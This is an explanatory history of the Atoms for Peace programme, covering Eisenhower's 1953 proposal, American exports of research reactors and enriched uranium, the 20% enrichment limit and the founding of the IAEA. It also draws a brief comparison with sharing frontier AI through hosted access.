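# Atoms for Peace: sharing nuclear technology in exchange for safeguards, and whether frontier AI could be shared the same way

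## What Eisenhower proposed in 1953 and why

Atoms for Peace was an American programme for sharing civil nuclear technology with other countries during the Cold War. It was named after President Dwight D. Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to a new international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, which promised in return to use them peacefully and accept inspection. The programme helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still inspects civil nuclear plants. Some recipients, including India, also used the help in developing nuclear weapons.

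### Why reactors and bombs overlap

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy, along with two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat or the neutrons, while a bomb lets it multiply as fast as possible, so most of the energy comes out within about a millionth of a second.

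Uranium from the ground contains 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by exploiting the tiny difference in mass between the two forms. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and bombs generally use about 90%. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched. More than half of the effort needed to reach 90% goes into getting from 0.7% to 4%, so reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than the percentages suggest. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its owner rearranges it and runs it for longer.

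Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. It hardly exists in nature, but it forms inside any reactor that contains uranium-238, when a nucleus absorbs a neutron and turns, over some days, into plutonium-239. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone dissolves the fuel in acid and chemically separates out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium, which hasn't been enriched. Each hydrogen atom in heavy water carries an extra neutron, so the water slows neutrons down while absorbing very few of them. A government with heavy water, natural uranium and a reprocessing plant can therefore make plutonium for bombs without enriching anything.

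Civilian and weapons programmes also need some of the same skills, such as calculating how neutrons move through a reactor core and handling irradiated fuel by remote control.

American officials understood this before there was much of a civil nuclear industry. In 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who later became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, oversaw a report on international control of atomic energy. It described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Peter Lavoy, a former Pentagon official, quotes the line in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

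### International control and secrecy, 1946 to 1953

Acheson and Lilienthal reasoned that no government should develop atomic power on its own, because even a mostly peaceful programme might yield material for bombs. They proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own and run all the dangerous operations, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and leave only the harmless ones to individual countries. Lilienthal and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wanted the new body to take control at once, while Acheson insisted that the United States hand over control in stages.

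President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it tougher. His version let the authority punish even minor breaches, and it sent major ones to a new council in which no country would have a veto. The United States, which then had nine bombs, would keep its weapons until the system of control and inspection worked. The Soviet Union, four years into its own weapons programme, saw the plan as a way to freeze the American lead. Its ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, refused to place any branch of the Soviet economy under foreign control. He demanded that the Americans destroy their weapons first, with a weaker control body to follow. The two governments could not agree on whether control or disarmament should come first, and the talks failed.

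Congress meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which made the whole American nuclear programme secret and put it under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to Lavoy's Arms Control Association article, the commission's rules on classification and export licences effectively banned the release of sensitive industrial data as well as weapons designs. The United States and Britain had also been trying since 1944 to buy up the world's uranium and thorium, both of which reactors can turn into bomb material. They gave up when both metals turned out to be too plentiful to monopolise.

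None of this stopped the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in August 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952. The weapons were also becoming more powerful. According to the Eisenhower Library's introduction to the period, the hydrogen device the United States tested in November 1952 had a yield of 10 megatons, equal to 10 million tons of TNT, and destroyed the island it stood on.

### From the Oppenheimer panel to the speech

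Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the same month that a panel of consultants under Oppenheimer finished a report on disarmament. The report warned that the Soviet Union might soon be able to wreck the American economy in one surprise attack. The lecture notes *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) trace this way of thinking to NSC 68, a White House strategy paper of 1950. Its drafters assumed that Moscow would attack only once it could destroy the 100 most important American cities, and that half of its bombs would fail to reach their targets. They therefore put the danger point at 200 bombs, which they forecast the Soviet Union would have in mid-1954. Oppenheimer's panel was far less precise. It thought that 600 bombs might be enough, or that it might take 15,000, depending on air defences and much else. Both estimates measured the danger by the size of the Soviet stockpile,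 not by how many other countries might get the bomb.

Oppenheimer urged the new president to be frank with the public about all this. The White House set up a speechwriting effort called Operation Candor under C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, but the drafts were too grim to deliver. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton weapon that used some thermonuclear fuel.

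*The Agency Loses Its Initiator*, an obituary by the senior IAEA official John Hall, reprints Eisenhower's own account of the idea. The president "hit upon the idea of actual physical donations" from the American stockpile to a common fund, with the Soviet Union donating too. In September he told his assistant Robert Cutler, who within minutes was writing to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Cutler asked Strauss to suppose that both countries turned over "X kilograms" of bomb-grade material to the United Nations.

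Strauss was unenthusiastic about the idea. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of Strauss (1953), *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, he replied on 17 September that it deserved more study but was impractical for the time being, because the United States knew too little about Soviet stocks and production. To prevent theft, he suggested that the agency keep its uranium diluted in liquid, so that a thief would need a supertanker to carry off enough for one bomb. Strauss and Jackson worked on the draft over breakfasts at a Washington club and gave the project the code name "Wheaties".

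### The proposal

Much of Eisenhower's speech was about war. According to the Eisenhower Library's text of the *“Atoms for Peace” Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), he said that the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He concluded that other countries, "possibly all others", would in time acquire the knowledge that a few then had, and that having more weapons could not by itself prevent the damage of a surprise attack.

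The offer takes up only a few paragraphs. The governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, would make joint contributions of natural uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations. They would settle the ratios in private talks, and Eisenhower expected the first amounts to be small. The agency would store and guard the material, and then, as its more important task, find ways of allocating it to peaceful work, above all to electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower gave four aims for any such plan:

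- to give researchers everywhere enough material for peaceful experiments;
- to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles;
- to show all peoples that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than about armaments;
- to open a new channel for talks between East and West.

Eisenhower's proposal was much more modest than Baruch's plan. The agency would hold only what governments chose to give it, own no mines or enrichment plants, and have no power to punish anyone. Eisenhower presented this modesty as its main virtue, because work could start without the mutual suspicion that any system of worldwide inspection would arouse.

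*Atomic Control Plan*, a memorandum that the head of the State Department's planning staff wrote three weeks after the speech, held that a complete plan had to cover the production of atomic material from the mine onwards, its storage, and its use, and had to guard against secret production outside known plants (Bowie, 1953). Eisenhower's proposal covered only storage and, for the donated material alone, use. It let production continue as before. The speech did not specify what a country receiving uranium would have to promise or who would check, so it lacked the inspections and pledges for which Atoms for Peace later became known.

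Soviet officials raised another problem when American diplomats took the plan to them in March 1954. According to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program*, they asked how the United States could hope to limit the spread of weapons by helping other countries build power reactors, which would produce plutonium. The objection was correct, because Strauss's diluted solution protected the donated uranium from theft but did nothing about the plutonium that would form in a recipient's reactor.

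### The motives

Eisenhower's first aim was to slow the Soviet build-up without asking for inspections that Moscow had already refused. Equal donations of bomb material would take a larger share of the smaller Soviet stock. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the United States had material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union had material for 100. If each gave away 50 bombs' worth, the Americans would lose a twentieth of their stock and the Soviets half of theirs. Eisenhower and his staff called this "Baruch by the backdoor", and as late as 1956 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Congress that the programme's main attraction was that it would keep Moscow from amassing enough material for a devastating attack.

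So the motive looks real, but the plan was badly suited to it. Strauss pointed out that hydrogen bombs get far more explosive power from a given amount of fissionable material, so once the Soviets had them, donations would gain little time. He also doubted that the donations would ever be large enough to matter. According to *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (Sokolski, 2024), an essay by a former Pentagon nonproliferation official and severe critic of the programme, Oppenheimer thought the link with disarmament sentimental and illusory. Soviet planners could make the same calculation as Strauss, and the two countries never made a joint contribution.

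A Soviet refusal would still have been useful to Washington, however, because Moscow would then be the government that had turned down electricity for poor countries. Officials' own files contain plenty of evidence that they saw the offer as propaganda. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) describes a formal "program to exploit" the proposal. The board, a White House committee, had approved this program within months of the speech. Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, gave the subject more consistent attention than any other, partly to counter protests abroad against American bomb tests. In the period the report covers, the government's press service sent 91 news items on the subject to overseas posts, and audiences in 34 countries watched newsreel footage of peaceful atomic work, some of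 it with no indication of who had supplied it. In an earlier draft of the publicity plan, from February 1954, the board acknowledged that the initiative would not solve disarmament straight away.

The publicity raised unrealistic expectations. Eisenhower had told the United Nations that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future", and by the end of 1954 the board was warning that people abroad expected it sooner than the technology or the costs justified. At a February meeting of the National Security Council (1955), Cutler called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that lacked the technical base to use it. Dulles feared that the offer might prove "a dud and a bluff". Eisenhower answered that technicians had checked every line of his speeches for false optimism, and told the council to press on. A policy paper the next month estimated that economically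 competitive power was a decade or more away.

That meeting also gives the best evidence for another motive, the fear that the Soviet Union would take the lead. Dulles said he dreaded the results if the Soviets pulled ahead in peaceful atomic energy. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, thought it would be a terrible mistake even to let them catch up, and recalled how the speech had transformed attitudes towards the United States in New York. Lavoy, in the Arms Control Association article, argues that this was the main reason Eisenhower abandoned secrecy, because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer nuclear help of its own and an American refusal to share would give it a victory in the developing world. This is plausible, but the minutes date from 14 months after the speech, so they are better evidence of why the administration continued the policy than of why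 it started.

There is even more reason for caution about treating uranium ore as a motive for the proposal. The policy paper of March 1955 lists continued access to foreign uranium and thorium among the purposes of nuclear exports. When the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reviewed the policy in 1957, they judged its success under five headings, one of which was access to foreign source materials. The US government had failed to buy up the world's ore, so it had good reason to stay friendly with the countries that mined it. But neither the speech nor Eisenhower's account of how he had the idea mentions ore, and it probably mattered more in the later programme than in the original proposal.

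The American arsenal grew from 1,005 weapons when Eisenhower took office to more than 20,000 eight years later, according to Lavoy. In October 1953, less than six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower approved a strategy under which the armed forces would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". It seems fairer to read the peace offer as compatible with this build-up than as a sham. At that rate of production, the United States could give some uranium away and hardly notice, while a donation of the same size would hurt the Soviet Union. But given the build-up, Eisenhower could not have expected his plan to shrink the American stockpile.

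Preventing the spread of weapons to new countries ranks surprisingly low in this record, given that Eisenhower had predicted that spread in his speech. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* links the low ranking to his advisers' focus on the threat of a Soviet knockout blow, which seems right. The men who designed the offer saw countries that received research reactors mainly as audiences to win over, and few thought of them as future nuclear powers.

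### Access without ownership

Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted an international body to own the means of making nuclear material. Eisenhower proposed that the countries with those means keep them, and that other countries receive material to use. This kind of arrangement, in which the supplier lets others use a technology but keeps the means of making it and the power to decide about it, can be called access without ownership. Nuclear technology only partly fit this description, even after Congress relaxed the 1946 Act in 1954 to permit exports. The fuel and the reactor were on the recipient's soil, and a running reactor made plutonium there regardless of what the supplier had decided.

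Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can be shared in a way that leaves the supplier with more control. Anyone with a copy of a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run the model and change it. Under hosted access, the model runs on the supplier's computers and users send it requests over a network, so nobody outside gets a copy and the supplier can monitor the traffic or cut it off. A country that leads in AI could offer others hosted access in exchange for promises about how they will use it, much as the United States did with reactors and fuel. It is less clear that the promises would be easier to check, or that other governments would want to depend on a model that a foreign supplier can switch off.

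## What the United States supplied and what it kept

When Eisenhower made his offer in December 1953, U.S. law did not allow him to deliver it, and Congress did not rewrite the law until the following August. One purpose of the resulting *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* was to share the benefits of peaceful atomic energy with other countries as widely as technology and American security would permit. Exports then went through bilateral agreements, treaty-like documents that set the terms of supply between the United States and each recipient.

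Most of the trade was in research reactors, small reactors that produce neutrons for science, medicine and training, not electricity. By June 1959, the United States had agreements in force with 41 countries and West Berlin, according to a progress report to the National Security Council by the Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1959). American firms had 17 research reactors running abroad and 16 more under construction.

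### The promises in an agreement

Reactors and enriched uranium could go abroad only under an agreement that met section 123 of the Act. Congress required the recipient to guarantee that it would maintain the safeguards in the agreement, that it would not use transferred material for atomic weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and that it would not pass on the material, or any secret data that came with it, unless the agreement allowed this. The president had to find in writing that the deal carried no unreasonable risk to American security. The agreement then went before the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for 30 days, but Congress did not have to vote on it.

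The promise about military use applied to material that the United States transferred, but the Act did not mention the plutonium that would form from that material in the recipient's reactor. In early 1957, State Department and AEC officials noticed a similar gap in the government's policy and wrote that guarding this new material was at least as important as guarding the fuel. Negotiators could close the gap in individual agreements. The 1958 plan for supplying Euratom, the atomic energy community of six western European countries, covered material produced from American fuel.

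For civil cooperation, the Act barred the sharing of secret data on how to design or make weapons. But it let the president authorise the sharing of secret data on reactors, and even on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. So officials, not Congress, decided to withhold enrichment technology.

The National Security Council's policy paper NSC 5431/1, of August 1954, called for small reactors abroad, fuelled with uranium of less than "weapons quality" and built without American money. NSC 5507/2, of March 1955, extended the programme to power reactors. It also said that used fuel should ordinarily go to American plants for chemical processing, or to plants under some acceptable international arrangement. This would keep any one recipient from controlling reprocessing.

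### One reactor, from agreement to used fuel

Denmark went through most of these steps in the normal order. Its agreement was one of 13 that took effect in July 1955, on the 25th. The Danes then ordered a 5-megawatt research reactor for their laboratory at Risø from Foster Wheeler, an American engineering company. The project had an estimated cost of $1.4 million, and the US government contributed $350,000. In November and December 1958 the commission shipped two lots of fuel for the reactor, containing a total of 6.2 kilograms of uranium-235. It leased the fuel to Denmark rather than selling it.

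The grant shows how quickly the United States departed from its rule against spending American money. Between May 1956 and June 1959 the government awarded 19 such grants of $350,000 each, to recipients that included Brazil, Spain, Israel, South Korea and South Vietnam. The grants covered about a seventh of the projects' estimated cost. American firms sold the reactors commercially, and about a dozen were competing for export orders by early 1957. American Machine and Foundry won six of the 19 grant-aided projects. In 1955 its president, Morehead Patterson, was also the US representative in the international atomic energy negotiations, according to TIME's *The Atom* (1955).

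Fuel came only from the government, which under the 1954 Act owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. The commission supplied the enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment plants, and the recipient paid to have it turned into fuel elements. In November 1956 Eisenhower approved a price of about $16 a gram for uranium enriched to 20%, down from $25 the year before. When the used fuel came back for reprocessing, the recipient got credit for the uranium-235 left in it. The United States also offered to buy any plutonium at $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, which gave recipients a reason not to keep it.

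Research agreements provided for small quantities of uranium-235. Brazil's allowed 6 kilograms, and in 1958 Brazil asked for 12. Power agreements provided for much more. Japan's allowed 2,700 kilograms over ten years.

### Training and published knowledge

A reactor was of little use to a country without people who could run it. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) describes plans for a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, to open that March. The course would last about seven months, include lectures and practical work on reactors, and cost about $500 in tuition. The board thought underdeveloped countries would benefit most from the school. It expected up to 20 foreign students, but 31 came, from 19 countries.

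By June 1958 the first seven courses had enrolled 328 foreigners, according to the progress report for the first half of that year in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Other courses were shorter or more specialised, such as a four-week course at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on using radioactive isotopes. A year later the commission counted 1,021 foreign nationals who had taken its formal courses, and it had helped arrange individual training for more than 800 others.

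The commission also gave away technical libraries. Each held about 10,000 of the commission's research reports, 28 bound volumes on American nuclear work, and abstracts of some 50,000 papers and articles. Recipients would get the same updates as American libraries, and the United States asked them to share their own unclassified papers in return.

The largest release of technical information came at the United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955. The United States had proposed the conference and supplied much of the information. State Department and AEC officials later called the conference the programme's greatest concrete accomplishment so far. In December 1956 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to go further and declassify everything essential to designing, building and operating civilian power reactors. India later used reprocessing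 chemistry released in these years when it built its own plutonium plant.

Officials wanted the programme to spread this knowledge, and it did. The knowledge was also the only part of the offer they could never take back.

### The 20% line

When NSC 5431/1 called for fuel that was not of "weapons quality", the government had not officially defined the term. Within weeks, the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor staff proposed a definition in *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. They recommended treating uranium with up to 10% uranium-235 as not of weapons quality in any amount. Uranium with 10 to 20% would also be acceptable if the total in any one country stayed under a cap, which was lower for more enriched material. They conceded that a country holding the full amount might in theory make one small weapon, but thought it would take "the utmost ingenuity".

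The upper limit on enrichment was a compromise, because reactors using less enriched fuel needed more uranium-235. American research reactors commonly used uranium enriched to about 93%. The staff estimated that a reactor redesigned for 20% fuel would need only about a fifth to a quarter more uranium-235, while one using 10% fuel might need two or three times as much. The staff asked for 100 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for between 3 and 50 reactors or test assemblies, depending on the design. One popular small type used less than a kilogram, while a facility for experiments with slightly enriched uranium might need 30. The Operations Coordinating Board noted that by 1 December the government had publicly announced a set-aside of 100 kilograms.

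The drawback of less enriched fuel is that it makes more plutonium, because it contains more uranium-238. By the staff's figures, the largest design they considered, a 30-megawatt reactor for testing materials, would make 0.6 grams of plutonium a day with 20% fuel and only a small fraction of that with 93% fuel. At 0.6 grams a day, it would take about 27 years to make the 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. The 20% limit therefore made sense for research reactors of this kind, because the uranium was a more immediate danger than the plutonium.

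But no reactor in the United States had yet run on fuel enriched to between 10 and 20%. The staff expected that only the fuel elements would need redesigning. Redesigning them proved harder than expected, and the limit lasted less than four years.

By early 1957 the commission was making exceptions for gram quantities used in research and for limited amounts in reactors that test materials. In March 1958 it authorised exports of uranium enriched up to 90% for research reactors generally. It said that more enriched fuel would make foreign reactors cheaper and more efficient, and that American manufacturers had had "considerable difficulty" making sound fuel elements at 20%. Under the new rule, no reactor core could hold more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235, and the recipient had to accept the stricter safeguards that the commission wrote into power agreements.

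The limit also changed form. In 1954 the staff had wanted to cap a country's total holdings of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%, but the 1958 limit applied to each core, so a country with several reactors could hold several times as much. A list of shipments from September 1958 to June 1959 shows the effect. The earliest entry at 90% enrichment is Denmark's fuel in November. By June the commission had shipped about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at that enrichment to Denmark, Australia, Canada and Belgium, including about 11 kilograms to Canada. None of these countries was an obvious risk, but recipients were by then asking to amend their research agreements to get more uranium and higher enrichment, and the commission now had a precedent for agreeing.

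The United States is commonly said to have exported more than 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in total, to about 30 countries. The progress reports of the 1950s can't confirm that figure, but they show that by June 1959 the country had sent abroad only 286 kilograms of uranium-235 at all enrichments combined. If the total is right, nearly all of the material left after that date. The large flow of bomb-usable uranium therefore came from the relaxed rule of 1958, not from the programme's original design. In 1978 the United States reversed this policy and began helping foreign operators convert their reactors to fuel enriched below 20%. It later took back used fuel from many of them. It is harder to establish how much of the original total it has recovered, partly because reactors had consumed some of the uranium-235.

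### Electricity that was not ready

Research reactors did not supply electricity to what Eisenhower had called the power-starved areas of the world. In February 1955, at the meeting where Dulles and Cutler voiced doubts about the offer, the National Security Council discussed a draft policy that called only for continued study of large power reactors abroad. Dulles asked Strauss whether the United States would actually build them in advanced countries such as Belgium, Britain and Canada. Strauss said those countries would build their own, with their own money and American advice.

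Nobody at the meeting seems to have had a firm plan for the poorer countries. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defence, wanted to drop plans for building power plants abroad for the time being. Cutler warned that most such plants would need an American subsidy. Eisenhower disagreed, arguing that a reactor that was uneconomic in the United States might still pay in the Andes, or in Paris, where he had heard that coal cost $62 a ton. The draft also proposed that American and foreign scientists build an experimental power reactor together in the United States. Strauss predicted a "Tower of Babel", and Eisenhower was also unimpressed with the proposal. The council sent the draft back for revision and asked Strauss for a report on costs.

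Eisenhower insisted on moving fast with Turkey, a strong ally that badly needed more electric power. Turkey's agreement was the first to take effect, on 10 June 1955, but four years later it still covered only research.

Much of the rest of the power programme also made little progress. By early 1957 nobody had applied to the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, for a loan to build a power reactor, and the government had budgeted no grants for one. Thomas Murray, one of the atomic energy commissioners, dissented from that year's progress report. He thought that by 1960 the only reactor producing industrial power in quantity would be the one at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, unless the government itself built several large ones. Officials also planned a nuclear centre for Asia in the Philippines, then scaled the plan back. By mid-1959 they had concluded that even the smaller version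 was not justified, because Asian governments would not contribute enough money.

Richer countries made some progress. In the year to June 1959, American firms signed five contracts or letters of intent for power or demonstration reactors abroad, including two large ones in Italy. By then, though, western Europe had a glut of coal and less need for nuclear power. Eisenhower had allocated 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for use abroad, but only 286 kilograms, less than 2%, were sent. The gap was mostly due to the lack of power reactors, which would have used fuel on that scale.

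### Who owned what

The programme only partly followed the idea of access without ownership. The table sorts its parts by who owned them and by what the United States could still do after delivery.

| Item | Owner | American control after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | Recipient | Could refuse new fuel |
| Leased uranium | United States | Could ask for it back or refuse more |
| Sold uranium and heavy water | Recipient | Could hold the recipient to its promises or refuse more |
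| Training and published reports | Recipient | None |
| Enrichment plants and weapons designs | United States, which did not export them | Complete |

The United States kept title only to the fuel it leased, and a good deal of the fuel was not leased. Of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 exported at 90% enrichment in 1958 and 1959, the Atomic Energy Commission sold slightly more than half. It leased nearly all the fuel at lower enrichments. The 1954 Act permitted sales because Congress had insisted on American title only while the material was inside the United States. In 1964, according to OpenJurist's *Title 42*, Congress repealed compulsory government ownership at home as well.

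The commission sold heavy water but did not allow leases until the year ending June 1959. India had bought some by February 1955. Selling it seems backwards, because the commission gave up ownership of the material that made its other controls easiest to avoid. With heavy water, a buyer could run a reactor on natural uranium, without American enrichment.

Title to fuel was also weaker abroad than at home. In a war or national emergency, the commission could enter an American company's plant and take back the uranium it had supplied. It had no such power over a reactor in Denmark, where it depended on the Danes to honour the agreement. Its real means of pressure was to refuse the next delivery, which was more effective the sooner the reactor needed one. By the commission's 1954 figures, one load of fuel lasted about a month in a 30-megawatt testing reactor. In a pool reactor, a common research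 type, it lasted 500 days at 1 megawatt and 4,000 days, or about 11 years, at a tenth of that power. Many of the grant-aided reactors were 1-megawatt pool types, so a cut-off might have taken a year or more to have any effect.

The United States controlled enrichment most tightly, and for most of the 1950s countries outside the Soviet bloc had almost no other source of enriched uranium in quantity. It had less control over reprocessing. NSC 5507/2 had allowed for plants under international arrangements, and the United States gave substantial technical advice on the design of one that 12 European countries were building together at Mol, in Belgium.

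The enrichment monopoly also gave other governments a reason to end it. State Department and AEC officials reported in 1957 that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, was reluctant to depend on the United States and seemed to be planning for sources of nuclear material outside American control. France took about two-thirds of the uranium-235 on the 1958–59 shipment list, nearly all of it on lease, and in January 1959 began building its own full-scale enrichment plant. Britain was selling Italy and Japan power reactors that ran on natural uranium. American studies kept finding that slightly enriched fuel gave cheaper electricity, but planners in Washington recognised that foreign buyers might hesitate to commit to a fuel that only the United States could supply.

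## How the proposal became the International Atomic Energy Agency

The talks to create the international agency Eisenhower had proposed went on alongside the bilateral deals. On 19 March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of a statute. The Soviet government replied that the plan avoided the question of nuclear weapons and would tend to speed up the arms race. It wanted all governments to renounce the weapons first. On 1 May the United States answered that it would set up the agency with or without the Soviet Union. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), an article by two Americans who had worked on the talks, dates the first sign of progress to that September, when Moscow agreed to treat peaceful uses separately from disarmament.

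By then the American plan had begun to shrink. Without Soviet donations, the agency had no disarmament reason to hold uranium. According to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Lodge told the General Assembly in November 1954 that the agency might do better as a clearing house for requests than as a keeper of material. A country would apply to the agency, and a supplier would ship the uranium directly to that country. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, and then worked at the agency for more than 20 years.

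The United States drafted the text with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, South Africa and Portugal. It had invited most of them because they produced uranium. The eight planned to finish the text and set up the agency before asking others to join. Countries outside the group complained. Burma's delegate to the General Assembly regretted that the organisers had left out Asia and Latin America. A year later Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between countries that made goods and countries that supplied raw materials.

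On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered the future agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. It first insisted that no country should have a privileged position, but by October it was asking for permanent seats on the governing board for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The group then grew to twelve countries by adding the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and met in Washington from February to April 1956. In September, delegates from 82 countries met in New York to finish the text, where any change required a two-thirds majority.

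### The objections to inspection

The hardest arguments were about safeguards, meaning the records, measurements and inspections meant to detect the use of civil nuclear material for weapons. Under the draft, the agency would inspect only what it supplied or what governments asked it to inspect. Bechhoefer and Stein expected countries already making enriched uranium or plutonium not to apply for its help, so its inspectors would mostly visit other countries. Several developing countries compared this to colonialism.

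The physicist Homi Bhabha, who spoke for India, made the most detailed case. He argued that safeguards on natural uranium would favour countries that mined their own, since they could fuel reactors without asking anyone. He also objected that safeguards would follow material from one generation to the next. If the agency supplied uranium for a reactor, it would also inspect the plutonium that formed there, then any reactor that used the plutonium as fuel, then the material that reactor produced, so a country that accepted help to start its programme would never be free of inspectors.

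Another clause let the agency demand custody of any separated plutonium a country did not need for reactors it was running or building. Bhabha said this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's future board, dominate the countries it helped. French and Swiss delegates worked out a compromise. In the final text, the country itself names the reactors that will use the plutonium, and the agency must promptly return any surplus once there is a peaceful use for it. India also won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those relevant to the particular project. American, British and Canadian negotiators preserved most of the agency's other rights.

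Bhabha was right that the rules were unequal, but he also had a reactor to protect from inspection. India planned to run Cirus, a research reactor that Canada was helping it build, on natural uranium, and the exemption he wanted would have kept inspectors away from the fuel. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, supported him on the exemption.

Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed that countries could ask the agency to inspect any of their own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would volunteer. The conference accepted the clause anyway, and a drafting committee, meeting late at night, did not bother to work out who would pay for the inspections.

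The conference approved the Statute unanimously on 23 October 1956. It took effect the following July, and the agency held its first General Conference in Vienna in October 1957.

### What the Statute gave the agency

Under its Statute, the agency aims to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. American officials had worried about combining these aims before the New York conference. Every reactor the agency promoted would be another one to watch, and they doubted that inspection would work. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, then in charge of international activities at the Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace and decided it should not. Withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower,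 and officials thought it would leave the market to suppliers who cared less about diversion, the movement of civil material into weapons.

One practical reason to give both jobs to one body was that aid could get inspectors into a country. Membership alone obliges a country only to pay its share of the budget. It accepts inspection when it takes the agency's help or agrees to inspection in some other way. But this link between aid and inspection soon weakened, because most of the agency's aid was training, visiting experts and equipment, which the agency decided did not count as an "agency project" and needed no safeguards.

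The Statute also allows the agency to act as a bank for nuclear material. Members can offer it material, and it may not refuse enriched uranium or plutonium. It may build storage facilities, guard the material and supply it to other members for a fee. Delegates expected the agency to handle large amounts of this material, which was part of the reason Vienna's position on the border between the Western and Soviet blocs made it attractive as a headquarters.

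The Board of Governors holds most of the power. It approves safeguards agreements and judges whether countries have broken them. It reports violations to the Security Council, where the great powers have a veto. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can return a budget to the Board but cannot rewrite it.

The Conference elected only ten of the first Board's 23 members. India devised the formula for most of the other seats. Five went to the countries most advanced in atomic technology, understood to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Five more went to the leading countries in regions those five did not cover: India, Brazil, South Africa, Australia and Japan. The last three went to uranium producers and a provider of technical help. Nine of the twelve negotiating countries gained nearly permanent seats, and the other three were to serve every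 other year. India had led the campaign against unequal inspection, but the formula it devised for the Board was also unequal and worked in its favor.

The eight-nation draft had reserved Board seats for countries that contributed material or help, but the twelve dropped that condition. Bechhoefer and Stein warned that the agency could justify such a Board to the world only if it soon had substantial amounts of nuclear fuel to distribute.

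### Why the stockpile stayed empty

Eisenhower made the largest pledge on 26 October 1956. In *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute* (1956), he promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match whatever other members gave before July 1960. Britain pledged 20 kilograms and the Soviet Union 50. If all three had delivered, the United States would have supplied 5,070 of the 5,140 kilograms, including its matching contribution, or nearly 99%. The original idea was meant to reduce the Soviet stockpile, and a Soviet contribution of 50 kilograms would have done almost nothing to achieve that.

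The American pledge was also less generous than it looked. The 5,000 kilograms came out of the 20,000 already set aside for use abroad, so the pledge took nothing more from the weapons stockpile. The United States would hand over the material only as approved projects needed it. In the same statement Eisenhower mentioned agreements with 37 countries and negotiations with 14 more, all of which could deal with Washington directly.

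Apart from what Fischer calls "minute exceptions", none of the pledged material went to the agency in Vienna, which neither built a store nor hired guards. The agency did arrange some sales, but its part was a formality. A government would ask for a research reactor or its fuel, the agency would sign an agreement, and the manufacturer, nearly always American, would ship directly. Mexico and Yugoslavia each obtained a power reactor this way, probably because they did not want to buy openly from a superpower. Pakistan got American enriched uranium for a power reactor through a similar agreement. The total supplied this way is hard to establish, but the agency's own stock stayed close to zero for six decades.

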